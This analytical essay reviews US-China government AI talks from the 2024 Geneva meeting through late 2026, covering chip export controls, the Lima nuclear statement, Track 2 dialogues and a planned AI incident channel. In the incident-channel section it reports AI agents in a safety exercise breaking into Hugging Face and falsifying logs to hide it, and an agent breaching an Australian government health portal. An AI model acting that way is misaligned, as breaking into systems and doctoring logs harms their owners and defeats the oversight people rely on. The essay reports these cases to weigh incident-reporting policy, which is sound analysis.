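American officials also brought a grievance to Geneva, complaining about Chinese misuse of AI. Keaten and Chan (2024) note in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China* that the White House did not explain what kind of misuse it meant. Chinese scholars blamed the Americans for spoiling a useful conversation. In Global Times' *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), Li Haidong of the China Foreign Affairs University accused the United States of weaponising AI to preserve its advantage. The newspaper added that Washington was already planning to restrict Chinese access to the most advanced AI models as well as to chips. Global Times is a state newspaper and its experts tend to agree with the government, but Reuters also reported the plan that month. Officials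 have some reason to question the purpose of a proposal for joint safety work when the other government is preparing new restrictions.

### Three explanations for the poor result

In *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026), Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment blames a mismatch in which the Americans bring technical experts to discuss extreme risks in detail and the Chinese bring foreign policy experts who want export controls lifted. In the Brookings Institution's *From Geneva* (2026), Ryan Hass, who directs the institution's China centre, calls the meeting "shambolic" and says the two sides had not agreed on an agenda beforehand.

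The mismatch in expectations is well documented, because the two governments had described the talks differently since Woodside. Vocabulary was also a problem, because a single Chinese word covers both "safety" and "security", as participants noted in an unofficial dialogue recorded in the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue on the Digital Economy* (2025). American officials expected this difficulty, since they told the South China Morning Post that the talks would compare how each country defined "risk" and "safety".

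The mismatch in personnel is less clear. China's science, industry and cyberspace agencies all sent people to the talks, and the two leading Americans were policy officials. A list of agencies doesn't show how much the delegates knew about AI, so Singer may still be right. Accounts also differ on whether the talks were unprepared. China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024) mentions months of preparations, although these apparently did not produce a common agenda.

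Better preparation would have spared the Americans a surprise, but it probably would not have changed the outcome. Even if Beijing had sent nine machine-learning researchers, who might have taken more interest in the American worries, the Chinese government would still have wanted the chips.

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, emphasises distrust. He told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally regard any American proposal to limit a capability "as being a trap". The suspicion has some logic, because a limit on the most advanced systems does most harm to a country that is behind and hopes to catch up, and the United States was openly trying to keep China behind. Sullivan himself was associated with the policy that caused this suspicion. The Wire China's *Jake Sullivan on Keeping Ahead of China* (2026) describes a "Sullivan doctrine" of staying several generations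 ahead in chips and AI.

Americans were suspicious too. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and went to Geneva, doubts that China is as uninterested in human-level AI, or as ignorant of its risks, as it claims. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) describes a view held by some in Washington that China joins AI dialogues to buy time and narrow the gap.

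Some of what looked like distrust may have been disagreement about the facts. Sullivan also thinks that Chinese officials found loss of control abstract, because China was concentrating on using AI in its economy and was less preoccupied with building a system that could do everything. If so, they may have thought the American priorities strange without suspecting a trap. But some Chinese scientists already shared the American concern. In March 2024, two months before Geneva, Chinese and Western scientists, including the computer scientists Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio, signed a statement in Beijing at a meeting of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They agreed that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help.

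The remaining explanation is that the two governments wanted incompatible things. Sullivan said in PBS's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China* (2026) that computing power is the most important ingredient in AI and that the United States must keep its advantage in it. China wants that advantage to end. Better translators or warmer relations would not remove this disagreement, because both governments already understood it.

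This is the best explanation of why the conversation turned to chips. Distrust alone would more likely have produced evasive answers, but the Chinese delegation made a specific complaint that Xi had already made at Woodside. Distrust and disbelief do help explain why the discussion of safety was so easy to abandon. A delegation worried about runaway AI might have complained about chips and still talked about safety.

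### Chips for safety

At Geneva, the United States wanted China to commit to stronger safety measures, and China wanted the United States to ease its controls on advanced AI chips. Singer thinks Washington should reject any deal that trades one for the other, as it did in 2024.

The United States has good reasons to refuse to trade chips for safety commitments. China could use the chips immediately and nobody could make it give them back, while a safety commitment takes years to carry out and is hard to check. The trade also treats safety as a favour that China does for the United States. If the dangers are as great as the American delegates said, China should want the precautions for its own sake, and a government that expects something in return for them has a reason to delay them.

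A counterargument is that Chinese officials might be less suspicious of safety limits if the people proposing them were not also withholding chips. Releasing the chips in stages, as China carried out each measure, would reduce the risk of being cheated. But it would not satisfy Americans who want to keep the lead however careful China is, and Sullivan's view of computing power suggests that the Biden administration included such people.

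The Trump administration has since given up part of this leverage by allowing sales of some advanced chips to China, which it taxed, according to the National Committee's document. Sullivan objected that the exports helped China with its biggest problem.

### One sentence in Peru

Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents on 16 November 2024 in Lima, Peru. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that they "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024) has the same sentence with "stressed" in place of "affirmed". WBHM's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI and nuclear* (2024) reports that China had not made such a statement before.

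The sentence on nuclear weapons does not mention AI, although both governments put it in a paragraph about AI. The rest of that paragraph differs between the two versions. The American one includes the need to address AI risks, improve AI safety and develop military AI in a "prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese one has none of these phrases and refers only to international cooperation and "AI for good for all". Beijing's summary of the Woodside summit had also left out risk, although its summary of the Geneva talks had mentioned it.

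The agreement covers less than later descriptions suggest. The Los Angeles Times, for instance, describes it as keeping AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons, which involves much more than the decision to use them, including detecting an attack, assessing it and passing on orders. Under the agreement, an AI program could arguably still report incoming missiles, recommend a response and give a president three minutes to press a button. A human would have made the decision to use nuclear weapons, even if he did little more than agree with a machine. The agreement also doesn't define human control, provide for inspections or mention conventional weapons.

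Nover (2024), in *China says no to AI-powered nukes*, called the statement a big victory for Biden. When the Geneva talks began, military AI expert Paul Scharre had described the same goal as "a low bar to clear", according to Keaten (2024) in *Top US and Chinese officials begin talks on AI in Geneva*. The United States had made its own pledge in 2022, so repeating it required no new concession from Washington. Sullivan told reporters in Lima that there was no imminent risk of anyone handing nuclear weapons over to AI. In the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), he defended the statement as a place to start and said the danger was that two nuclear powers would be unable to agree on anything in this field.

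Even so, Beijing took a long time to accept the statement. Sullivan (2026), in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*, writes that Chinese officials are inherently sceptical of American proposals to reduce risk. Russia had also opposed similar language in international bodies, so by agreeing, China would be seen to differ from a close partner. If that is right, China's willingness to accept this small diplomatic disadvantage is some evidence that it wanted an agreement with Washington, but hardly any evidence about how it will run its nuclear forces.

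The statement on nuclear weapons succeeded where the broader talks failed, mainly because it didn't require either side to slow its AI development, disclose anything or give up chips. Xi criticised the export controls at the same meeting and Biden defended them, but they still agreed on nuclear weapons. This supports the view that the conflict over chips was the main obstacle in Geneva, since distrust was presumably about as great in November as it had been in May. The comparison is imperfect because presidents can settle things that mid-level officials can't, and because Biden was about to leave office and wanted to hand over a stable relationship.

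### What Geneva contributed

The dates make it doubtful that the Geneva talks helped produce the Lima agreement, although the American summary of the Lima meeting presents it as "building on" the AI dialogue. Sullivan says in his article that the sentence took more than a year to negotiate, and in his PBS interview that it took nearly a year. Either figure means negotiations began months before Geneva, and the longer one means they began at about the time of Woodside or earlier. Martina and Hunnicutt reported that the State Department was already pressing China and Russia on the same point before the delegations met in Geneva.

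The Geneva talks may still have helped the proposal. The Japan Times reports that both delegations stressed their wish to prevent a nuclear war triggered by a computer, and Sullivan writes that they identified areas of risk that needed more work. But he says the meeting produced no significant results, and he had a better channel in his own high-level meetings with his Chinese counterpart. The two countries had also co-sponsored each other's AI resolutions at the United Nations that year. The presidents would probably have agreed on the sentence even without the Geneva talks.

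There is equally little evidence that the talks did harm. Xi objected to export controls before the talks, his officials did so in Geneva, and he did so again in Lima in much the same terms. The United States did not soften its policy on chips, but its officials had announced beforehand that it wouldn't. Neither government broke off contact, and both called the discussion constructive. On this evidence, the talks left tension between the two governments roughly unchanged.

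Any damage from the Geneva talks was to the reputation of dialogue. Singer says the talks have made people, including former American officials, sceptical of official AI talks between the two countries. That resembles the disillusionment after Oslo, on a much smaller scale. Sullivan drew the opposite lesson and urged Donald Trump's incoming team to continue the talks.

### The pause, and the meetings that continued

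They did not take his advice. The Fudan scholars write that the two governments had scheduled a second round, but that it did not go ahead as planned after Trump returned to the White House. Sullivan says the new administration favoured a hands-off approach to AI and was not very interested. Within a week of the Geneva talks, RSIS (2024), a research school in Singapore, had warned that a Trump administration might suspend them. The change of government therefore explains the pause better than the bad meeting in Geneva does, although Biden's officials also held no second round in their remaining eight months in office.

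Trump and Xi mentioned AI as a field with good prospects for cooperation when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. When they met in Beijing in May 2026, they announced that the official dialogue on AI would resume.

Meanwhile, scientists, former officials and company representatives kept meeting. Diplomats call such meetings Track 2, as opposed to Track 1 talks between governments. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who had run the Pentagon's AI centre, went to one in Thailand in the same month as the Geneva talks. He told DefenseScoop (2024) that the whole point was to have candid discussions that governments might not be able to have officially. Brookings and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run a dialogue on AI and national security for seven years, and Hass says it often seems to make no progress, then makes a lot in one meeting. Some meetings have narrow subjects. American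 and Chinese experts met in Vienna in December 2025 to discuss AI and nuclear energy, according to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *U.S.-China Expert Meeting on AI and Nuclear Energy* (2026).

The most detailed agreement came from the dialogue that the National Committee and a Chinese partner held in Beijing in October 2025. Both delegations recommended that their governments:

- agree not to launch cyberattacks on each other's AI data centres or critical infrastructure;
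- begin official talks on AI safety, concentrating on ways of testing systems that both countries could use;
- set up a separate high-level dialogue on loss of control, made up of leading laboratories and safety experts and protected from the ups and downs of the relationship.

These participants went well beyond what the officials had managed in Geneva, and they gave chips a chapter of their own. They accepted that American restrictions on advanced chips would probably continue and asked for narrower, clearer rules. Perhaps it helped that nobody in the room could change the restrictions. A former official can call export controls harmful and move on to the next item because she isn't there to get them lifted.

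The same lack of power makes the value of these meetings hard to establish. They may have preserved some knowledge and personal contacts, and participants described such talks as often the only place where the two countries still had substantive exchanges. But when American officials explained in May 2026 why they wanted to talk to Beijing again, they cited alarm over Mythos, a new model from the American company Anthropic that was unusually good at breaking into computer systems. Chinese thinking about extreme risks had also changed by then, and Singer points to experiments as well as conversations to explain the change. The Shanghai AI Lab had run its own tests for such risks, and one of Anthropic's founders said the results were similar to his company's.

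David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a former American official who takes part in the Brookings dialogue, considers it an advantage that governments can pick up ideas from these meetings and deny where they got them. This deniability also means outsiders may be unable to tell which meetings influenced policy.

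## The United States–China AI talks of 2026

In Geneva, the Chinese delegation had treated runaway AI as an academic worry. By May 2026, Chinese analysts could point to a real system, Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model whose skill at breaking into computers had alarmed officials in Washington. On 13 May, the day Trump began a visit to Beijing, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations published an essay that cited Mythos as an example of how fast general-purpose AI was advancing. The institute, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, warned that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological and financial trouble. A newsletter article, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), summarises the essay and other Chinese views from that week.

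This shared alarm helps explain why the two governments started talking again. It is harder to say what the talks achieved, because relations were already improving for other reasons.

### From the Beijing summit to the first session

Trump and Xi agreed on official AI talks during the visit, which ended on 15 May. As after the Woodside summit, the two governments described the plan differently. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying the two countries would set up a protocol so that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". Four days after the visit, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the governments would talk. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he gave no agenda beyond promoting AI's development and improving its governance.

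The difference mattered less than in 2024 because the American proposal had changed. South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026) reported that both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing AI. Neither country has to fall behind the other to keep hacking tools from criminals.

Even so, such a protocol would not affect the two countries equally. A company can cut off a criminal who uses a model on its servers, but it can't take back a model it has published for anyone to download. Chinese companies publish many of their best models this way. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University warned during the summit that AI security should not become an "all-purpose justification" for measures such as restricting open-source models.

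Bessent expected the talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about 18. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session around 20 September, during the eighth round of the two countries' trade consultations. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026) calls it their first AI dialogue "under the China-US economic and trade consultation mechanism", wording that excludes the earlier talks in Geneva.

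Public accounts of the session contain very little detail. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges in that round as candid, in-depth and constructive. Chinese officials used the same three adjectives in November for talks about farm products, quoted in News' *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (2026), so we can learn almost nothing about the AI session from them. Bessent called the September meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026), but he was talking about trade as well.

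Mid-level diplomats and security officials led the Geneva talks, whereas He and Bessent are senior enough to take a proposal straight to their presidents. But AI safety now shares a negotiating channel with tariffs, minerals and chips, so a dispute over any of them could stop the AI talks too.

That hadn't happened by early November. In a video call on the 6th, the Chinese side expressed serious concern about recent American trade restrictions, and both sides then agreed to keep using the channel, according to Xinhua's *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026).

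### Two accounts of the Washington agreement

Xi made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September, a few days after the first session. The two governments announced that they would hold further AI talks and set up a channel for AI incidents. The Chinese column of this table follows Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The American column combines VOA's description of the arrangement with Bessent's speech of 10 November, as reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

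| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | A dialogue on artificial intelligence |
| Subject | Shared risks and ways of testing advanced models | "AI-related risks and benefits" |
| Next round | Expected around the Shenzhen summit | November |
| Incident channel | Direct alerts about serious incidents | Communication about "AI-related incidents" |

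The difference in names is harmless, but the word "benefits" may not be. China has long complained that American controls deny it a fair share of AI's benefits, so its negotiators could use the word to bring up chips again. The Chinese phrase for incidents is also broader than the American one and could cover anything from a runaway program to a wave of fraud. Two short announcements are weak evidence, though. *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from the Taiwanese newspaper udn, describes the channel as one for major emergencies, which is close to Bessent's version.

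The two accounts agree on commitments, since there are hardly any. Neither government promised to test a model, delay one or tell the other what it was building. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a longer version of the report on Bessent's speech, says that he expected an exchange of best practices for testing models before release. It also says that when Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

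Xinhua credits the agreement to Xi's visit, while udn says the two teams had already agreed on the channel at the session led by He and Bessent. If udn is right, the channel is the clearest result of the AI talks themselves.

Beijing avoided overstating the importance of the arrangement. When a reporter asked Guo whether a two-country format meant that China was moving towards the American approach to AI governance, he repeated that the United Nations should be the main channel, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026). He added that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington.

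### What the incident channel would need

Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents. Without such rules, a government may have no incident information to share with the other.

One attack shows how hard this could be. From 11 to 13 July, nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform where developers share AI models, and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. The agents had been taking part in a safety exercise. OpenAI found out only on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to the company's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

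If the agents had attacked a Chinese platform instead, Beijing could have spent a week looking for the culprit. Even a perfect direct line to Washington would not have helped then, because nobody on the American side knew there was anything to report. A legal duty to report would have helped only if it also made companies watch their agents more closely.

The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents warrant an alert. Triolo suggests one trigger could be an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

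Each threshold has a weakness. Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached one of its government health data portals, and Triolo's trigger would miss that case because it happened in neither country. Under Chan's threshold, officials might wait until they knew how much harm had been done, and by then the victim may have blamed a government. But a very low threshold could be just as bad. If the governments exchanged 200 alerts a year and only two concerned anything like an attack, the duty officers would soon treat every alert as routine.

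Triolo thinks the channel would also need dedicated technical staff to read the alerts, perhaps at existing AI safety institutes or at new regulators. Melanie Sisson of Brookings adds that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach the leaders of both countries. The staff would therefore need to understand the technology and know which incidents to report to those leaders immediately.

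Triolo expects the channel to remain useful when tension is high, but only if both sides can protect sensitive information. This is difficult because an alert has to contain enough detail to be believed. A government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident, so the claim alone would not be convincing. Sending the network addresses that the runaway agents were using would be more convincing, because the other side could then block them, and an attacker would be reluctant to allow that. The addresses also reveal little about how the model works.

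The AI incident channel so far seems to be little more than an agreement to build one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted on 17 November that public statements did not say who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. By comparison, the 1963 agreement on the Washington–Moscow hotline specified the circuits and even how the encoding tapes would be delivered. The United States and China may have settled more in private.

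### The Shenzhen understanding

Bessent announced an understanding on military AI after the Shenzhen summit of 19 November, but it appears in no written statement, and his wording leaves unclear whether it covers all military decisions or only major actions. He said in the same sentence that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

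The first rule would cover a single drone choosing a single target, but under the second, a general might approve an operation and leave a machine to choose thousands of targets within it. Centrum.cz's Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* raises the question of whether approving the whole operation would be enough or a commander would have to confirm each strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the two governments also have not said which operations count as major or how anyone would monitor compliance.

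The Chinese account is even vaguer. According to Global Times (2026), Xi said the two countries should guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry's report on the meeting mentions no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz. China has apparently neither confirmed nor denied Bessent's version.

The Peru statement of 2024 covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but both governments published it. The Shenzhen understanding is much broader but much weaker, because Beijing has never published a promise not to build weapons that select their own targets, and it could truthfully say so in a dispute over one.

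Both militaries also have a reason to interpret the understanding narrowly, since waiting for a human slows a machine down. Kitsch Liao told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries. US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September, five days after Xi's visit ended. Frudd (2026), in *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*, describes its purpose as expanding the military's AI and drone capabilities. Such a command wouldn't necessarily breach the understanding, because a drone can fly itself and still need a person's permission to fire.

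Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and said that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if they destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". In Shenzhen, however, he opposed "any form of globalist regulation". Light rules agreed between the two countries would fit all of these statements, but he didn't say what the rules would be.

### The session due on 27 November

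The next AI session was supposed to work out such details. udn reported that the two governments had confirmed it for 27 November and that their teams had been meeting in person and online to settle the agenda and participants. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still said the next round was due that month.

It is unclear whether the November session took place, as by 4 December there was no clear public report of it or its results. The two sides may have met quietly, or postponed the meeting until the presidents' next summit in December. Bessent and the Chinese media had both publicised the September session within a day or so, so a quiet success in November is less likely. A delay of a few weeks would mean little in itself, given how late the first session was.

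### Chips, Nvidia and accusations of hacking

The American rule of 16 November on renting chips abroad is the strongest evidence that the talks did not restrain the competition. The new restrictions have reportedly slowed the development of some Chinese models (News, *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls*, 2026). Alibaba and Tencent told investors that Chinese laboratories would have to rely more on Chinese chips. Alibaba's chief executive said the company was training the next version of Qwen, its main AI model, on chips it designed itself.

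Bessent described the same shift from the American side. The most advanced chip that China can buy under American licences is Nvidia's H200, the company's second-tier AI chip. He told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few of them because they were trying to build their own, and that China was probably many years behind. If he is right, the restrictions could hold China back for some time. But if China stops buying American chips, it also has less to lose when Washington threatens to withhold them.

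The rule came during a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang, its chief executive, resigned in November after admitting to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean company suspected of diverting restricted chips to China. City News Service's *Daily Buzz* (2026) reports that Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump intervened. Huang told two congressional committees that he had not shared sensitive information with her and that Nvidia had not diverted chips. At a later public hearing, on 3 December, he said he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips.

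A News says that the new export controls followed the allegations. The allegations explain the controls better than anything that happened in the AI talks, so it is hard to argue that the talks provoked them. The timing doesn't prove that the allegations caused the controls, however, since Washington had been tightening chip controls since 2022. Bessent said that the allegations didn't come up when the presidents met.

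American officials also called Chinese AI dangerous. Bessent claimed that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from Chinese models. This cannot be literally true, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were built with an American company's models. The claim was also awkward because Bessent led the American delegation and was due to discuss AI accidents with the Chinese a week later.

Trump announced the joint guardrails at a press conference on 20 November, where he also said that "whoever wins SI wins". The models of arms races suggest that a government that believes this has a strong reason to race even if it trusts its rival. Trump may not believe it literally. His administration still lets China, the only serious competitor, buy the H200, which would be strange if he thought the race would decide everything. But Chinese officials can't be sure what he believes, and they still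 have to decide how seriously to take the remark.

Other quarrels had little to do with AI. On 25 November the United States announced plans for new tariffs on several trading partners, including 20% on China. A few days later, three American government bodies warned companies about the risks of doing business in China. According to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026), companies that comply with American sanctions or export controls could have their assets seized under new Chinese regulations. China's commerce ministry called the warning a smear. On 4 December, Guo accused Washington of building a "technological iron curtain".

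### Which signs of tension rose and which fell

The AI talks and the quarrels took place during a thaw in relations that had begun before either. DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a collection of expert comments on the May summit, describes the summit as a further step in six months of mutual de-escalation. By then the United States had eased some chip controls and China had suspended restrictions on rare earths and other minerals. The AI talks can't have caused any improvement that began before May.

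| Sign of tension | Change by early December | Most likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| The presidents' tone | Friendlier | The thaw that began in late 2025 |
| Contact between armed forces | More frequent | Separate military talks and the thaw |
| Chinese ban on mineral exports | Still suspended | The trade truce |
| American chip controls | Tighter | Smuggling and the wish to stay ahead |
| American tariffs | New ones planned | Excess manufacturing capacity |
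| Accusations over hacking and business risks | Sharper | The technology race and new Chinese regulations |
| Plans for warning of AI accidents | Agreed in principle | The AI talks |

China's policy on mineral exports is perhaps the best sign that tension has fallen. In December 2024 China banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in semiconductors and weapons. Many observers saw the ban as retaliation for Biden's expanded chip restrictions. The latest chip rule was a similar provocation, but eight days after it, on 24 November 2026, China extended its suspension of the ban rather than reinstating it.

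This restraint probably has more to do with trade than with AI. The extension runs only until 27 January. In VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American research institute, points out that this date roughly matches the end of the two countries' tariff truce. China would have had good reason to protect the truce even if neither side had raised AI safety.

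Military contacts followed a similar pattern. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes two days of talks on crisis communications in Washington early in November. A working group on safety at sea then met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, starting two days after the Commerce Department issued the chip rule. China has often suspended military contacts when it was angry with Washington, so its decision to go ahead is mildly encouraging. However, a rule about renting chips is much less serious than a military crisis, and the two armed forces were still working on their memorandum on preventing accidents. The Korea Times attributes the slow progress to disagreements within the American administration.

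The incident channel and the plan to compare testing methods are the results that can most reasonably be credited to the AI talks. Both concern the subject the delegations discussed, and Bessent named them when he explained what the dialogue was for. Before the May summit, however, Xiao Qian, a scholar at Tsinghua University, had already recommended a way of communicating about AI incidents.

It is less clear whether China's plan to control exports of its own AI came out of the talks. Beijing has proposed restrictions on AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data. This resembles Bessent's request in May to keep powerful models away from criminals and other non-state actors. If the plan did come out of the talks, it would be the first real restraint they had produced. But A News mentions it alongside the dispute over chips, and China could equally want to keep its best tools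 for itself or to answer American controls with its own.

There is little sign that the talks increased tension. China protested American restrictions in the same channel that handles AI, and the two governments kept talking afterward. The chip rule led Beijing to complain about a broken consensus, but China had objected to chip controls long before 2026, and it did not retaliate or withdraw from the talks. The talks probably had a small effect on preparations for AI accidents and almost none on the AI race.

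### The arguments over continuing

Supporters usually defend the talks as a beginning. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do about them at home. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November, but thought even a modest agreement could provide a foundation for later ones. Tsinghua's *China-U.S. Cooperation After Resuming Intergovernmental Dialogue on AI* (2026) goes a little further and suggests that keeping channels open may itself reduce risk.

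The best and most concrete argument for the talks is that they could give the United States and China an open channel to use if an AI agent from one country broke into the other's computers without orders. AI agents have already broken into other people's computers this way, and one reached a foreign government's system. A channel would be useful even if the two countries still distrusted each other completely, and neither would have to give up any chips to set one up. But the argument depends on the channel working, and an agreement will not stop a reprisal if nobody staffs the channel.

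Sceptics can point out that nothing agreed in 2026 obliges either government to do something it would otherwise have avoided. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of September may be close to the most the relationship allows. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so both have a reason to keep competing. He still thinks talking could help the two governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

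The Carnegie Endowment objects to trading chips for safety, but the incident channel requires no such trade. A sceptic could therefore accept the channel and still reject anything more ambitious.

Gilad Abiri makes a different criticism in Caixin. He calls the September agreement a good first step but says an alert works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Bessent's plan to compare testing methods comes close to this, but it would not require any company to use them. Abiri thinks an idea that has become American policy stands in the way, and Trump's remarks about regulation suggest that the obstacle is real.

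Most of the Chinese experts who wrote about the May summit did not expect a sweeping agreement either. Xiao called a broad framework for cooperation unrealistic and preferred to focus on specific dangers that both countries face. She warned that one side could mistake an AI malfunction for a deliberate attack. This is the strongest Chinese argument for an incident channel, and it is almost identical to the American argument. She also suggested that the two countries rehearse AI emergencies, either together or in parallel, which could show whether officials know whom to call.

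Her colleague Sun Chenghao wants to build on the Peru statement by bringing in other nuclear powers and adding detailed procedures for assessing risks, since he thinks a total ban on AI in nuclear command systems is unrealistic. Officials could also use his approach to make the Shenzhen understanding more useful, by taking one type of operation, such as an attack on a ship, and writing down which decisions a person must make.

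Cai is more concerned with who writes the rules. She says that the harder each country tries to gain security through better technology, the less secure both may become. But she says China would not accept "being folded passively" into rules for assessing risk that the United States wrote alone. Her objection is reasonable and applies to Bessent's exchange of testing methods. If American officials only ask China to adopt American tests, Chinese officials may suspect that the tests are a way of inspecting or limiting Chinese models. Designing a few tests together would be slower, but both sides could then believe the results.

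Chinese views differ on whether AI governance talks should be limited to two countries. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations argue that only China and the United States have the resources to lead the world towards effective AI governance. Cai warns against a closed club of technological powers and wants developing countries included, which is closer to the official emphasis on the United Nations. Although an incident channel can begin with two members, rules about open-source models would affect almost everyone.

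Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and the trade truce expires on 10 January. If they let the truce lapse, the AI talks will have to continue without the improved relations that have protected them so far. An incident channel that kept working through a new trade war would be much stronger evidence that dialogue helps than anything the two governments have announced in 2026.
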